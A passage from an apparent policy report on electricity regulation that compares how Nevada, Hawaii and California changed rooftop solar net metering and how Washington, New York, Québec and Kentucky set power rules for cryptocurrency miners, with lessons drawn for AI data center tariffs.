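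MacKay and Mercadal (2022), in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, a working paper from an energy research center at MIT, found a clearer and less favorable effect. They matched utilities in deregulated states with utilities elsewhere that had similar kinds of power plants, so that a jump in gas prices would affect both similarly. Earlier research had concentrated on the public auctions, but their data also covered private contracts between companies, which accounted for more than 85 percent of wholesale power.

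Costs fell modestly in the deregulated states, but prices rose. The gap between the retail price and the cost of producing one more unit of power grew by $15 per MWh between 2000 and 2016, or 19 percent of the 1999 price. Most of the increase came from producers and the rest from retail sellers. MacKay and Mercadal attribute the growing gap to market power. They reject gas prices as the main explanation because the gap kept growing after gas became cheaper in the second half of the period.

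The matching makes this the better evidence on prices, though it can't remove every difference between the two groups. States chose to restructure largely because their electricity was expensive, and whatever made it expensive may have kept affecting their prices. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, since an increase as large as the one MacKay and Mercadal found is within Borenstein and Bushnell's margin of error.

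Restructuring also had benefits. Nuclear plants that utilities sold to independent companies increased their output by 10 percent more than comparable regulated plants did, and Borenstein and Bushnell report that the extra power was worth $2.5 billion a year. They consider regional grid operators perhaps the clearest success of the period. These operators coordinate power plants over large areas, and some states that later joined them had never seriously considered opening their own markets. A state could therefore get part of the benefit without the risks of retail competition.

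This evidence suggests that North Carolina was probably right to stop. Southeastern states already had some of the lowest electricity prices in the country, so they had less to gain. MacKay and Mercadal found the largest increases where there was the least potential competition, and two utilities dominated North Carolina's market. Bryan Moore, a spokesman for the city-owned utilities, had warned about that in 2001. But the study commission stopped because of blackouts and bankruptcies in California, a reason that mostly didn't apply to North Carolina. Its customers were more likely to face a slow rise in what producers charged above their costs.

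More study in the 1990s might not have helped either state, because the market conditions were temporary. Spare capacity and cheap gas made market prices look permanently lower than regulated ones. Borenstein and Bushnell conclude that restructuring was "very poorly timed". Utilities sold plants that were seen as costly burdens but would have fetched far more in 2007, when gas was expensive. Illinois, Maryland and Maine then opened proceedings to consider undoing their reforms, but mostly lost interest after gas prices fell in 2009. A careful commission could have used accurate figures to recommend competition in 1998 and to reject it in 2007.

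## Do the findings last long enough to be used? Rooftop solar

The findings on rooftop solar changed while regulators were still writing their rules, whereas gas prices took years to change the findings on electricity competition. In July 2014 consultants told Nevada's utility commission that solar homes would bring other customers a small benefit. Seventeen months later the commission set that finding aside, partly because a price used to calculate it had halved, and in August 2016 the same consultants reported a substantial cost. Hawaii and California were changing the same pricing rule in these years, with better results.

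### One household's bill

The rule was net metering, which credits solar customers for exported power at the full retail price. Suppose a household in northern Nevada uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month and its panels produce 800. It uses 400 kWh of the solar power immediately and exports the other 400, so it still draws 600 kWh from the grid at night and on cloudy days. These quantities are invented, but the rates come from *Emerging Shadows in National Solar Policy?* (Davies and Carley, 2017), which compares Nevada's terms before 2016 with those its commission planned to reach by 2028.

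| | No panels, old rates | Panels, net metering | Panels, planned 2028 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed monthly charge | $12.75 | $12.75 | $38.51 |
| Power from the grid | 1,000 kWh at 11¢: $110 | 600 kWh at 11¢: $66 | 600 kWh at 10¢: $60 |
| Credit for exports | none | 400 kWh at 11¢: $44 | 400 kWh at 2¢: $8 |
| Monthly bill | $122.75 | $34.75 | $90.51 |

With net metering, the panels save the household $88 a month. Under the planned rates, they would save about $32. If the loan for the panels costs $60 a month, the household would go from $28 ahead each month to $28 behind.

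When the household's bill falls by $88, the utility saves less than that, because it buys less fuel but still has to pay for poles, wires and staff. If each solar kWh saves the utility 6 cents, the panels save it $48 a month, and other customers eventually have to cover the remaining $40, or $480 a year. The commission's estimate for the average solar household was close to that in northern Nevada, at $471 a year, and higher in the south, at $623.

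Solar companies dispute the 6 cents, arguing that panels also let a utility delay building plants and lines and reduce the power lost on the way to customers. In May 2016 the installer SolarCity and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated that each solar kWh left Nevadans at least 1.6 cents better off, Greentech Media reported. By that estimate, this household would save everyone else about $13 a month.

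Whether there is a cost shift therefore depends on what a solar kWh is worth. At least 24 states produced formal studies of that value in 2015 alone. In the studies that Davies and Carley reviewed, the net value ranged from less than 1 cent to almost 34 cents per kWh, depending mostly on which costs and benefits the consultants counted.

### Nevada's two figures of $36 million

Nevada's legislature allowed net metering for up to 100 customers in 1997, then raised the cap several times. In 2013 it asked the commission to study the program's costs and benefits. The commission hired the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), which took advice from solar companies, consumer advocates and utilities.

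The resulting report, *Nevada Net Energy Metering Impacts Evaluation* (Price, Pickrell and colleagues, 2014), estimated that systems installed through 2016 would leave other customers $36 million better off over the systems' 25-year lifetimes. Systems installed through 2013 would cost other customers $141 million, mainly because the utility had paid generous incentives to install them. Systems installed in 2014 and 2015 would benefit other customers by $168 million.

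Much of that benefit came from the extra credit Nevada's renewable energy law gave rooftop solar. NV Energy, the state's main utility, had to get 25 percent of its power from renewable sources by 2025, and the law counted each kWh from a rooftop system installed before 2016 as 2.45 kWh. One kWh from a roof could therefore save the utility from buying 2.45 kWh from a large solar farm later. E3 assumed power from such a farm would cost $100 per megawatt-hour in 2020.

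E3 also tried other prices. At $120 the benefit grew to $295 million, while at $80 it turned into a cost of $222 million. Each dollar off the price therefore cut the benefit by about $13 million, so the $36 million benefit in the main finding would become a cost if the price fell below about $97, 3 percent less than forecast.

The price soon fell much further. By December 2015 NV Energy had signed a contract for large-scale solar power at $50, and E3 used a price of $36 in its 2016 update, which two legislators had requested. The lower price cut the value of rooftop solar in meeting the renewable requirement by 95 percent, and cheaper natural gas cut the value of the energy it replaced by about half. E3 now found that rooftop solar shifted $36 million a year in costs onto other customers. This estimate counted savings on local power lines, which E3's main estimate in 2014 left out. Without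 those savings, the shift would have been $43 million.

The first figure covers 25 years and the second covers one. Spread evenly over 25 years at a 4.7 percent discount rate, which E3 used for its estimate of the state's overall costs, the 2014 benefit is about $2.5 million a year, compared with E3's later estimate of a $36 million annual cost. The comparison is rough because the first study included systems that nobody had installed yet.

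The Las Vegas Sun's *Study says solar customers shift utility costs to traditional ratepayers* explains that about $20 million of the new annual figure was for incentives the utility had mostly paid out already. Changing solar customers' rates could not undo that spending. Net metering itself accounted for roughly $15 million a year, which would raise other customers' rates by about 0.5 percent.

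Zachary Ming, who wrote the update, told Greentech Media that when market data change, "conclusions also need to change". E3 had published its spreadsheets in 2014, so anyone could have entered the $50 price in late 2015. Extending E3's published results in a straight line to $50 gives a lifetime cost of about $600 million, or around $40 million a year. The extrapolation is crude because E3 tested nothing below $80, but the result is in the same range as the estimate E3 published eight months later.

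Parties can still disagree when a model is public. Utility Dive reported that SolarCity used E3's 2014 tool to reach the opposite conclusion. SolarCity also objected that E3 had prepared the 2016 update privately, without the advisory process it had used the first time.

### Five months to set a rate

In June 2015, the Nevada Legislature passed Senate Bill 374 (*SB374*), which let customers keep signing up for net metering until net-metered systems totaled 235 MW. After that, the commission could not approve terms that unreasonably shifted costs to other customers. The bill gave NV Energy until July 31 to propose new terms and the commission until December 31 to rule on them. Solar companies reached the cap in less than two months.

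In August the commission voted 3-0 to keep net metering open until the end of the year. According to Vote Solar's *Nevadans Get Coal for Christmas*, Commissioner David Noble suggested then that the commission needed more time to examine new prices. The commission could not take more time because of the legislature's deadline.

NV Energy based its proposal on a cost-of-service study, which estimates what it costs to serve each class of customers, and called E3's kind of study irrelevant to setting prices. The utility estimated that solar customers would shift about $16 million a year in costs to other customers once they reached the 235 MW cap. The commission accepted the utility's study and listed 11 kinds of costs and benefits that could affect the value of net metering, but it counted only two, saying it had "insufficient time or data" for the other nine.

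Nevada spent a year on a broad study whose main result was out of date by the time it was needed, then had five months to replace it. The commission reasonably refused to rely on a solar price of $100 after the utility had paid $50. But it could have updated the price and kept the rest of the study. Instead it relied on another study that left out most of the disputed benefits.

The December order raised fixed charges and cut credits for both new and existing solar customers, in stages over 12 years. The Public Utilities Commission of Nevada's *Net Metering Overview* (2016) gives some of the reasons for including existing customers: customers who cost the same to serve should pay the same, and different generations of customers are difficult to track. The phase-in would also have left solar customers with about $100 million in subsidies over the 12 years. The commission's reply to people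 who had bought panels expecting decades of credits was that "all investments come with risk".

The commission's rule didn't last, even though the commission may have been right about the size of the cost shift. E3's later estimate of $15 million a year for net metering was close to the utility's $16 million.

### Nevada changes course

SolarCity stopped selling in Nevada and said it would move more than 550 jobs to other states. Sunrun and Vivint Solar, two other large installers, announced similar plans. New installations fell 92 percent in the first quarter of 2016. *The Impacts of Changes to Nevada's Net Metering Policy*, a national laboratory study, projected up to 363 MW of rooftop solar by 2030 under the new terms, compared with up to 1,280 MW under the old ones. Customers had already installed 226 MW by mid-2016, so the study projected at most 137 MW of further growth by 2030 under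 the new terms.

The treatment of existing customers caused the most anger. In July 2016 NV Energy itself asked to return them to the old terms, and a state court found that the commission had acted illegally by refusing to grandfather them. In September the commission unanimously approved a settlement among SolarCity, NV Energy and the state's consumer protection bureau. The settlement let an estimated 32,000 customers keep the old terms for 20 years, according to pv magazine's *Nevada regulators "grandfather" existing net metering customers under old rules* (2016).

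The commission approved this settlement about a month after E3 reported that rooftop solar was costing other customers $36 million a year. Nevada had cut the credits when its official cost-benefit study showed a benefit, and restored them after the update showed a cost. Politics and the law explain these decisions better than E3's findings do.

In December 2016 the commission also brought back the old credits for new customers in the north. Its chairman, Joseph Reynolds, quoted Abraham Lincoln's remark that "bad promises are better broken than kept", according to SEJ's *Nevada Restores Retail-Rate Net Metering in Sierra Pacific Territory*. The next year the legislature restored net metering statewide, with credits that started slightly below the retail price and fell in steps as more customers joined. Earthjustice's *Nevada Commission Delivers on Promise by Legislature and Governor* quotes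 an advocate who said the law had passed almost unanimously.

The dispute has since returned. NV Energy had about 105,000 rooftop solar customers in 2024, and it now says that other customers pay $50 million a year on their behalf, according to *Judge sides with NV Energy but peak demand case 'far from over'* (Gentry, 2026). That is roughly $480 per solar customer, close to the commission's 2015 estimates of $471 and $623. Both sets of figures rely on the utility's accounts, and the methods may differ. Still, the estimated cost to other customers per solar household has stayed fairly stable for a decade, while the number of solar households has more than tripled.

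The utility's estimate probably lasted longer because it depended mainly on how Nevada's rates recover fixed costs, and those rates change slowly. E3's estimate of a benefit depended on the future price of solar farms, which was falling fast. Similarly, if a commission studying data centers finds that a substation serves only one customer, that will probably still be true in two years, but a ten-year demand forecast may be badly wrong by the next annual update, as NERC's was.

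In September 2025 Nevada's commission unanimously approved two ways to reduce the shift, Utility Dive reported. In the north, NV Energy would calculate credits every 15 minutes, so new solar customers' exports at noon would no longer cancel out power they used in the evening. In the south, most households would pay a daily charge based on their highest 15 minutes of use. At 14 cents per kilowatt, a household that peaks at 5 kilowatts every day would pay about $21 a month, though NV Energy says most customers' total bills would fall.

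The state's consumer protection bureau argues that the 2017 law took away the commission's power to do this. *Demand charge opponents lose second round in two days, vow to appeal* (Gentry, 2026) reports that judges rejected that challenge and a similar one from Vote Solar in May 2026, and that both groups planned to appeal. The utility was supposed to start the daily charge in April 2026, but *NV Energy customers brace for impact of new daily demand charges* (Boger, 2026) reports a new start date of January 2027.

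### Hawaii sets interim terms

Hawaii had a more urgent technical problem. By early 2015 about 12 percent of its homes had solar panels, the highest share in the country. On some neighborhood lines, the panels could produce more power at midday than the homes were using. In 2013 the state's main utility, Hawaiian Electric, started making many customers wait for its approval before they installed panels, and thousands ended up in a backlog. The commission opened an investigation in August 2014.

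Fourteen months later, on October 12, 2015, the commission closed net metering to new customers. Hawaii PUC's *PUC Reforms Energy Programs to Support Future Sustainable Growth* (2015) explains that customers who already had net metering or had applied by that day could keep it. Because the deadline was the date of the order, customers couldn't rush to sign up after reading it. Nevada's solar companies, by contrast, had known that a cap was coming, and they filled it within weeks.

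New customers could choose between two interim options. Those who planned to use nearly all their solar power themselves could connect quickly, with no limit on how many could join, but would earn nothing for exports. The others could sell their extra power for 15 to 28 cents per kWh, depending on the island, compared with an average retail price of about 38 cents. The commission capped the total capacity of systems under this second option. Either way, households would pay at least $25 a month. The commission also ordered a new tariff with cheaper power at midday, to encourage customers to use electricity when there was plenty of sun.

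The commission left the long-term market for rooftop solar and batteries to a second phase. In 2017 it added options, including credits for power exported outside the sunniest hours and a program that let the utility limit exports when the grid had too much power. So Hawaii stopped offering the old terms, put temporary ones in place and kept studying. The cap limited how much solar could connect on export credits that might turn out to be too high or too low.

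This approach avoided a reversal like Nevada's. Existing customers kept net metering, and the legislature didn't bring it back for new ones. But the interim terms hurt installers. The capped option filled up within about a year on most of the grid, and new installations fell sharply.

It is less clear that the second phase of study made the difference. Hawaii's electricity is so expensive that even the lowest interim credit, 15 cents, was more than Nevada's old full retail credit of 11 cents, so panels could still pay for themselves after the change. Hawaii also protected its existing customers from the first day. The same protection would have prevented much of the anger in Nevada, even without a second phase.

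Hawaii's two-phase plan did help with changing prices. Its first estimates had to be good enough for only a few years, and a small cap limited the damage if they were wrong. Nevada's commission, by contrast, set a 12-year path for its credits while the cost of solar was falling rapidly.

### California takes nine years

In 2013, California's legislature ordered a replacement for net metering. A legislative analysis had put net metering's cost to other customers at about $60 million, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2026). The replacement had to keep rooftop solar growing sustainably, reflect its costs and benefits, and make the total benefits roughly equal to the total costs. These goals conflict, because the generous credits that make solar grow also shift costs to other customers.

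The state's utility commission adopted an interim tariff in January 2016 that kept the full retail credit but added a one-time connection fee, some charges that solar customers couldn't avoid, and prices that varied with the time of day. The commission expected to review these terms in 2019 but didn't open the review until August 2020. It considered 19 proposals, held 12 days of hearings and voted for a new tariff in December 2022. Households could still apply for the interim terms until April 2023, about four years after the review was supposed to begin.

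Those years mattered because rooftop solar was growing quickly. Capacity rose from roughly 2,000 MW in 2013 to more than 12,000 MW by the end of 2022. By the time California corrected its provisional rule, most of the solar that the rule was meant to govern had already connected.

California's study did shape the rule. Consultants at Verdant Associates finished the Lookback Study, a review of the interim tariff, in January 2021. They found that solar customers benefited while other customers' rates rose. The appeal court describes the study as the "foundation" for the 2022 tariff. The commission concluded from the study and other evidence that the old terms harmed low-income customers in particular and paid 3.8 to 5.4 times what exported power was worth. On those figures, a household that exported 300 kWh at a retail price of 30 cents per kWh would have earned a $90 credit for power worth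 between $17 and $24.

The new tariff bases the credit on the costs that exported power helps utilities avoid, including generation, power lines and greenhouse gas emissions. It is designed to let a new customer recover the cost of panels in about nine years. During the first five years, new residential customers of the two largest utilities could get a temporary bonus, larger for low-income households. Existing customers kept their old terms for 20 years after connecting.

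The commission adopted this tariff 23 months after the Lookback Study, a longer gap than the 17 months that made Nevada's benefit estimate obsolete. The Lookback Study's finding held up because it had a much larger margin. In Nevada, a 3 percent drop in the price of large-scale solar reversed the result. If that price fell 15 percent a year, Nevada's finding would last only about ten weeks. For California's old credits to be fair, exported power would have had to be worth almost four times as much. Even if its value rose 15 percent a year, that would take more than nine years. A commission could make the same calculation before relying on any study. It would need to know only how large an error would reverse the result and roughly how fast prices are changing.

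### How large is California's cost shift?

Estimates of the cost shift grew along with the number of panels and the price of electricity. In 2016 Greentech Media reported that E3 expected the shift to reach $3 billion to $5 billion a year by 2025. The state's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers before the commission, later put it at $8.5 billion for 2024. M.Cubed, a consulting firm working for the solar industry's trade association, replied that rooftop solar had saved other customers $1.5 billion that year.

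The $10 billion gap is too large to come from small differences in data. One major disagreement is about the power that a household produces and uses itself. The Public Advocates Office counts the household's savings on that power as part of the cost shift. Solar advocates think this is as unfair as charging someone for buying an efficient refrigerator.

In the Nevada example, counting only exports halves the cost shift. The household cut its bill by $88 and saved the utility $48, leaving a $40 shift. For its exports alone, it received $44 for power worth $24, a $20 shift. The advocates are right that other ways of using less electricity also leave fixed costs for others to pay. But the solar household still needs the wires at night, and the utility still has to recover their cost. A higher fixed charge for everyone would treat solar panels and efficient refrigerators alike, though it would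 also raise bills for people who use very little power.

The other main disagreement is about how much grid spending the panels have prevented. Nobody can observe the lines and plants that California would have built without rooftop solar, so this question may never be fully settled. The commission didn't need an exact total to conclude that the old credit was too high, but one would matter a great deal if the commission wanted to charge existing customers for their share.

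The new tariff quickly reduced demand for panels. Households rushed to apply before the April 2023 deadline, and new applications then fell by about four-fifths, by the industry's count. Home installations in 2024 were a little over half the 2023 total, though that total included many systems from the rush, and high interest rates probably explain some of the drop. More of the households that still bought panels also bought batteries, which let them use their own power in the evening instead of exporting it for little money. The tariff therefore encouraged more useful systems, but households installed far fewer of them, so it is doubtful that California has met the law's goal of sustainable growth.

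### California's courts stop deferring

Three environmental and consumer groups argued that the new tariff violated the 2013 law. A state appeal court rejected their case in 2023. The court applied a standard from 1968, which let the commission's reading of the law stand unless that reading had no reasonable relation to the law's purpose and wording.

In *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2025), the Supreme Court of California unanimously ruled on August 7 that this standard was too deferential and that courts must judge for themselves what the law means. It sent the case back to the appeal court without deciding whether the tariff was legal.

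The appeal court upheld the tariff again on March 9, 2026. It interpreted the law independently and concluded that the commission had acted within the power the legislature gave it, and that the commission could measure the benefits of rooftop solar by the costs that utilities avoid (Bond Case Briefs, *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission*, 2026). In April, the challengers asked the state supreme court to hear the case again (Center for Biological Diversity, *Petition for Review*, 2026), but the case became final on June 15. One of them, The Protect Our Communities Foundation (2026), has since asked for about $625,000 for its legal work, largely because it says it helped change the standard.

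The tariff survived three years of litigation, but the supreme court's ruling limits how much a long study can help a commission in California. Hearings and evidence can still support the commission's factual findings and its choices between lawful options, but they can't be used to get a court to accept a doubtful reading of the law. If the commission isn't sure it has the power to impose special terms on data centers, a short bill in the legislature may help it more than another year of hearings.

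The commission is collecting data on the first three years of the new tariff and plans another review. The foundation has already said it will repeat its losing arguments in that review, including its complaint that the tariff leaves out the value of the power that people use at home.

### Why California's cut lasted longer than Nevada's

| | Nevada | Hawaii | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the start of study to the rule | About two and a half years, from the 2013 law to December 2015 | 14 months to the interim terms | About two years to the interim tariff, nine years to its replacement |
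| Solar installed meanwhile | Rose from about 60 MW to the 235 MW cap | Growth continued from the highest share of homes in the country | Rose from about 2,000 MW to more than 12,000 MW |
| New credit for exports | About 80 percent lower by 2028 | 15 to 28 cents, compared with an average retail price of 38 | About 74 to 81 percent lower, before temporary bonuses |
| Existing customers | Lost the old terms, then got them back for 20 years | Kept the old terms | Kept the old terms for 20 years |
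| Did the rule last? | No. The commission and legislature undid most of it by 2017 | Yes. Net metering stayed closed, and later options replaced the interim ones | Yes, so far. Courts upheld it in 2026, and a review is due |

Nevada and California planned similar cuts for new customers. (The California percentages follow from the commission's finding that the old credit was 3.8 to 5.4 times too high.) California's longer study may have helped its rule survive, and its high electricity prices gave people more reason to keep buying panels. The clearest difference is that California exempted existing customers, while Nevada also cut credits for about 30,000 households that already had panels, giving them an immediate reason to fight the whole policy. People who haven't bought panels yet are much less likely to organize against a cut.

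Davies and Carley draw a similar lesson about existing customers, and they also blame how Nevada divided the work between its legislature and its utility commission. They think legislators should decide whether to support rooftop solar and leave the details of the rates to the commission. Nevada's legislature instead told the commission to prevent an unreasonable cost shift without saying how much support for solar was reasonable. R Street Institute's *Rash Ratemaking* also criticizes the 2015 order as drastic and notes that the legislature had required a decision by the end of that year.

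Protecting existing customers in Nevada would have cost $15 million a year and raised other customers' rates by about 0.5 percent, a small price for keeping the rest of the rule. It costs much more in California, where the commission waited until most of today's rooftop solar was already in place. A family that connected its panels in early 2023 can keep the old credits until 2043, regardless of what the next review finds. AEP Ohio's data center tariff has the same weakness because it exempts earlier contracts.

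## Do fast rules work, and do their lessons carry over? Cryptocurrency mining

Rooftop solar spread one house at a time over years, but cryptocurrency mining could strain a small town's power supply within months. Some regulators wrote rules for mining in weeks. Mining was also their closest precedent for AI data centers, because miners filled buildings with computers that drew power day and night.

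Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a digital currency's public record, and the winner earns new coins. Electricity is their main running cost, so they look for places where it is cheap, such as the hydropower regions of Washington State, upstate New York and Québec.

### How a mine differs from a data center

Demand in Chelan County, in central Washington, typically grew by about 4 MW a year. By early 2018, the county already had 22 high-density customers using an average of 13.5 MW, according to Lake Chelan Now's *PUD Commissioners Halt Work on Applications from Bitcoin and Similar Data Operations*, and miners had filed 19 applications for another 16.3 MW. Those applications equaled about four years of growth. Morris (2018) reported in *Bitcoin miners can now be charged extra for electricity* that miners accounted for as much as 33 percent of demand at some municipal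 utilities in New York. An AI data center is far bigger than these mining operations, but it usually connects to a far bigger utility, so a commission faces a similar problem.

Miners can leave more easily than AI data centers, though. Chelan County's public utility district described their machines as small and portable (Chelan County PUD, 2018). Miners' income also depends on the price of the coin they mine, and Bitcoin lost more than 70 percent of its value during 2018. Some AI data centers have much steadier income. TeraWulf, which started as a bitcoin miner, signed a 20-year agreement with the AI developer Anthropic in July 2026, WEKU (2026) reported.

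Miners can also switch off. Hydro-Québec, the government-owned utility that supplies most of Québec, had its mining customers cut their use 16 times in the winter of 2022–23. They cut between 74 and 80 MW each time but one, according to Hydro-Québec's *Usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2024). On February 3, 2023, they cut 77 MW for nine hours. Short-term power cost an average of C$348 per megawatt-hour during those hours, so buying that much would have cost about C$240,000.

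A utility therefore needs less permanent equipment for a miner than for a data center that has to run through every cold evening. A bad mining rule is also easier to correct, because fewer lines and power plants depend on it. Under the earlier formula for the value of waiting, this favors acting early, since a later amendment can undo more of the harm. So a fast rule that worked for mining might be too risky for data centers.

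### Two booms in Chelan County

Elected commissioners run the public utility districts in Chelan and Grant counties and set the rates themselves, without a state commission. In 2000, during the dot-com boom, utilities had faced customers similar to cryptocurrency miners, according to Clearing Up's *Bitcoin Mining, Megawatts and the Making of Rates* (2016). But Chelan had no special rate for miners when they started calling in 2014, so it stopped connecting large new customers that December.

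Wright (2022), the district's former manager, told Congress that safety was one reason for the halt. In one case, overloaded equipment started a fire in a vacant lot beside homes. In another, someone filled an apartment with mining machines and ran them remotely without the knowledge of the owner or the district.

The first moratorium covered anyone who wanted 1 MW or more, whatever their business. A year later the board narrowed it to customers who would use at least 250 kWh per square foot a year, according to Clearing Up's *Chelan PUD Extends Large Load Pause, Sets Hearings on HDL Rate* (2015). At that density, a 10,000-square-foot building averages about 285 kilowatts. The board was still considering a special rate in March 2016, 15 months after the moratorium began. According to Chelan County PUD's *High Density Load*, the board eventually adopted a rate for "server farms and similar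 technological operations", so it could cover a small data center as well as a mine.

When Bitcoin boomed again, the district stopped work on mining applications on March 19, 2018. Its staff couldn't see what a customer's machines were computing, but they had learned to recognize mining by how it used electricity from enforcing the first moratorium and the special rate.

The district used the second pause to write a separate rate for mining. Staff did "lengthy fact finding", gave several public presentations and heard from miners, according to Chelan County PUD's *Cryptocurrency Staff Report*. They designed the rate to recover the full cost of serving miners. It took effect on April 1, 2019, just over a year after the pause began, and came with an upfront charge for equipment, according to Lake Chelan Now's *Moratorium on new requests to end the same day*.

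Several mining companies sued Grant County's public utility district over a similar rate. The district had put miners in a new class for "evolving industries". After three increases, small miners would pay 13.7 cents per kWh and large ones 7.9 cents, according to Northwest News Network's *Cryptocurrency Miners Go To Federal Court To Block Crippling Electric Rate Hike*. In March 2019 the judge refused to block the rate, finding that the miners were unlikely to prove it arbitrary or discriminatory (Peterson, 2019, *Blocktree Props., LLC v. Pub. Util. Dist. No. 2 of Grant Cnty*).

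The miners also argued that Grant had inflated the number of companies interested in moving there, according to the U.S. District Court's *Order Granting in Part Def Renewed MSJ and Denying Plaintiff MSJ* (2020). They lost, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision on March 11, 2021, according to Energy News Digest's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Affirms Special Grant PUD Power Rate* (2021). Ohio's manufacturers make similar complaints about AEP Ohio's data center tariff. The Grant case is a useful precedent for a utility that wants to charge one new industry differently, though it doesn't bind an Ohio court.

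### New York acts in a month

On February 15, 2018, an association of 36 municipal utilities asked the New York Public Service Commission to approve Rider A, a set of special terms for high-density customers. The commission approved it on March 15, and it took effect on March 23. The commission skipped the usual comment period by declaring an emergency, according to its *Order Approving Tariff Amendments with Modifications* (2018).

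These towns had a limited supply of cheap hydropower and bought the rest of their electricity on the market. They spread the cost over all their customers, so when a miner moved in, everyone's price went up. In the city of Plattsburgh, two high-density customers using a little over 11 MW raised the city's energy costs by more than $200,000 in January alone, and the average household's bill rose by over 6 percent. The utilities estimated that a single 5 MW customer in the village of Akron would raise the average household's bill by about 30 percent.

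For example, suppose a village uses 10,000 megawatt-hours of hydropower a month at $20 each. A 5 MW miner arrives and uses another 3,600, which the village has to buy at $60 each. The village's monthly power cost rises from $200,000 to $416,000, and the average price rises from $20 to about $30.60. At that price, the miner pays about $110,000 for power that cost $216,000, and the other customers pay the remaining $106,000. Under Rider A, the miner pays the whole $216,000.

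The rider applied to customers above 300 kilowatts that used more than 250 kWh per square foot a year, while the densest ordinary customer used about 150. Customers that created enough jobs to qualify for a state economic development program were exempt. The others had to pay for any study and equipment they needed, and post a deposit equal to two months' bills.

The commission improved the utilities' proposal by adding a refund. A miner who paid $1 million for new equipment could get back up to $100,000 at the end of each year for ten years. One who left after three years would lose at least $700,000. This arrangement protected the town without making a long-term customer pay for the equipment both directly and through its rates.

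Plattsburgh also imposed a moratorium on new mines "until the city could figure out what to do", as MIT Technology Review (2022) reported. One miner there, Coinmint, had to post a deposit of $1,019,503. It appealed for two years and lost.

In July 2018 the commission let the town of Massena negotiate individual agreements with high-density customers who could help lower other customers' costs, according to Talk of the Sound's *PSC Approves New Cryptocurrency Electricity Rates for Upstate Utility* (2018). Supporters of provisional rules think regulation should work this way. The commission had adopted the March terms as temporary, and within four months it found that they needed more flexibility in one area.

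Rider A also applied to existing customers, which avoided one of the main weaknesses of AEP Ohio's tariff and California's solar rules. That was easier with miners, who had invested little in the towns and could move their machines elsewhere. Bitcoin's price collapsed the same year, so it is hard to tell how much the rider reduced mining.

New York's speed also depended on Chelan's slower work. The municipal utilities had asked for terms modeled on Chelan's high-density class, and they used the same threshold of 250 kWh per square foot. Because Chelan had already spent more than a year on the details, New York's commission could write a rule in a month much more safely.

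### A larger cost outside the towns

New York's commission wanted to stop miners from raising their neighbors' bills. *When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) later estimated that mining in upstate New York cost small businesses an extra $92 million a year and households an extra $204 million. By comparison, Plattsburgh's extra cost would have been about $2.4 million a year if every month had been as costly as January 2018.

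The economists used changes in the price of Bitcoin to separate the effect of mining on local power prices from the effect of changes in other customers' demand. When Bitcoin rises, miners use more electricity, but households have no obvious reason to. Comparing prices in towns with and without miners could have made mining look harmless or even helpful, because miners choose places with cheap power. The economists then estimated how households and small businesses respond to prices, and calculated what their bills would have been without mining.

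The method works only if Bitcoin's price affects local electricity through mining alone. This would not hold if, for example, a strong economy raised both the price of Bitcoin and businesses' demand for power. Earlier drafts of the paper gave different totals, so the exact figures are less reliable than the finding that mining raised bills. Local governments collected more business taxes, but Benetton and colleagues found that the extra revenue offset only a small part of the cost.

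Rider A couldn't recover most of this cost, because it covered only the extra power that a miner's own municipal utility had to buy. The most expensive plant in use sets the wholesale price, so new demand also raises the price for other utilities. In a presentation of the research, Morse explained that a rise in demand in one place affects the whole system.

A normal study probably wouldn't have found this price increase in time, since the economists published their estimate five years after the rule. Even if the commission had known, it's not obvious that miners should have paid for it. Any growing business can raise wholesale prices, and regulators don't usually make it compensate everyone else. But the finding matters for data centers because a tariff that charges them for every line and substation can still leave other customers with higher power prices.

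### Québec freezes requests and then holds hearings

Québec acted even faster than New York but postponed the permanent decision. By June 2018, blockchain companies, mostly miners, had requested several thousand MW. The provincial government told its energy board, the Régie de l'énergie, to deal with the requests quickly. Hydro-Québec filed its proposal on June 14, and four days later the board issued its first temporary order, *Ordonnance provisoire de sauvegarde et avis public* (2018). That summer, the board created a provisional customer class, stopped Hydro-Québec from processing new requests and set a high rate to discourage unauthorized mining.

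The board then held hearings on 12 days between June and November. It issued its decision on April 29, 2019, ten and a half months after the filing. It reserved 300 MW for new blockchain projects, in addition to 158 MW that Hydro-Québec had already promised and 210 MW on municipal networks (Régie de l'énergie, 2019). New customers had to cut their demand by 95 percent for up to 300 hours each winter. Anyone who used more than permitted would pay 15 cents per kWh for the excess.

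The hearings changed the utility's plan. In *The blockchain industry in Québec* (2018), Hydro-Québec first suggested a block of 500 MW. It also wanted companies to bid for power, starting at 1 cent per kWh above the normal price. The board rejected the auction and kept the normal price. It chose projects by a score instead, giving 90 of 100 points for jobs, wages and investment per megawatt and 10 for reusing waste heat. It also reserved at least 50 MW for projects of 5 MW or less.

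Demand was much lower than the requests suggested. When Hydro-Québec asked to stop allocating the block in November 2022, about 270 of the 300 MW was left after three and a half years, according to Electrical Industry's *Growth in Electricity Demand Expected to Continue in Québec*. As in Ohio, it's hard to say how many of the original requests were speculative. The price of Bitcoin had fallen soon after the rush, and some serious miners may have disliked the required winter cuts or scored badly on jobs.

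The freeze still worked. If Hydro-Québec had signed contracts for thousands of megawatts in the summer of 2018, it might have bought new power for customers who never arrived. Because the freeze came first, the board could take its time without the usual drawbacks of waiting. The freeze may have kept out some good projects that summer, but the board had the chance to reconsider them.

The board also kept checking its work. In a January 2021 decision, it ordered Hydro-Québec to report every year on mining customers too small for the special rate. In 2023 the utility tracked 42 such accounts, 26 of which it had found itself. Together they used 2,402 megawatt-hours, a combined average of less than 0.3 MW, so the exemption was doing little harm. Hydro-Québec also used the report to correct an error from the year before, when it had put these customers' use at peak times at 11 megawatt-hours instead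 of 104. Yearly reporting costs little and can catch mistakes that a single study would leave uncorrected.

### Three contracts in Kentucky

Kentucky's commission reviewed miners' power contracts one at a time. In October and November 2022, two utilities asked it to approve discounted power for three cryptocurrency mines. Each decision took about ten months. On August 7, 2023, the commission approved discounted power for a $25 million cryptocurrency mine on an old coal site, according to Louisville Public Media's *Ky. utility regulators approve discounted power for $25M cryptomining facility* (2023). The utility expected nearly $10 million in revenue from the mine over the ten-year contract.

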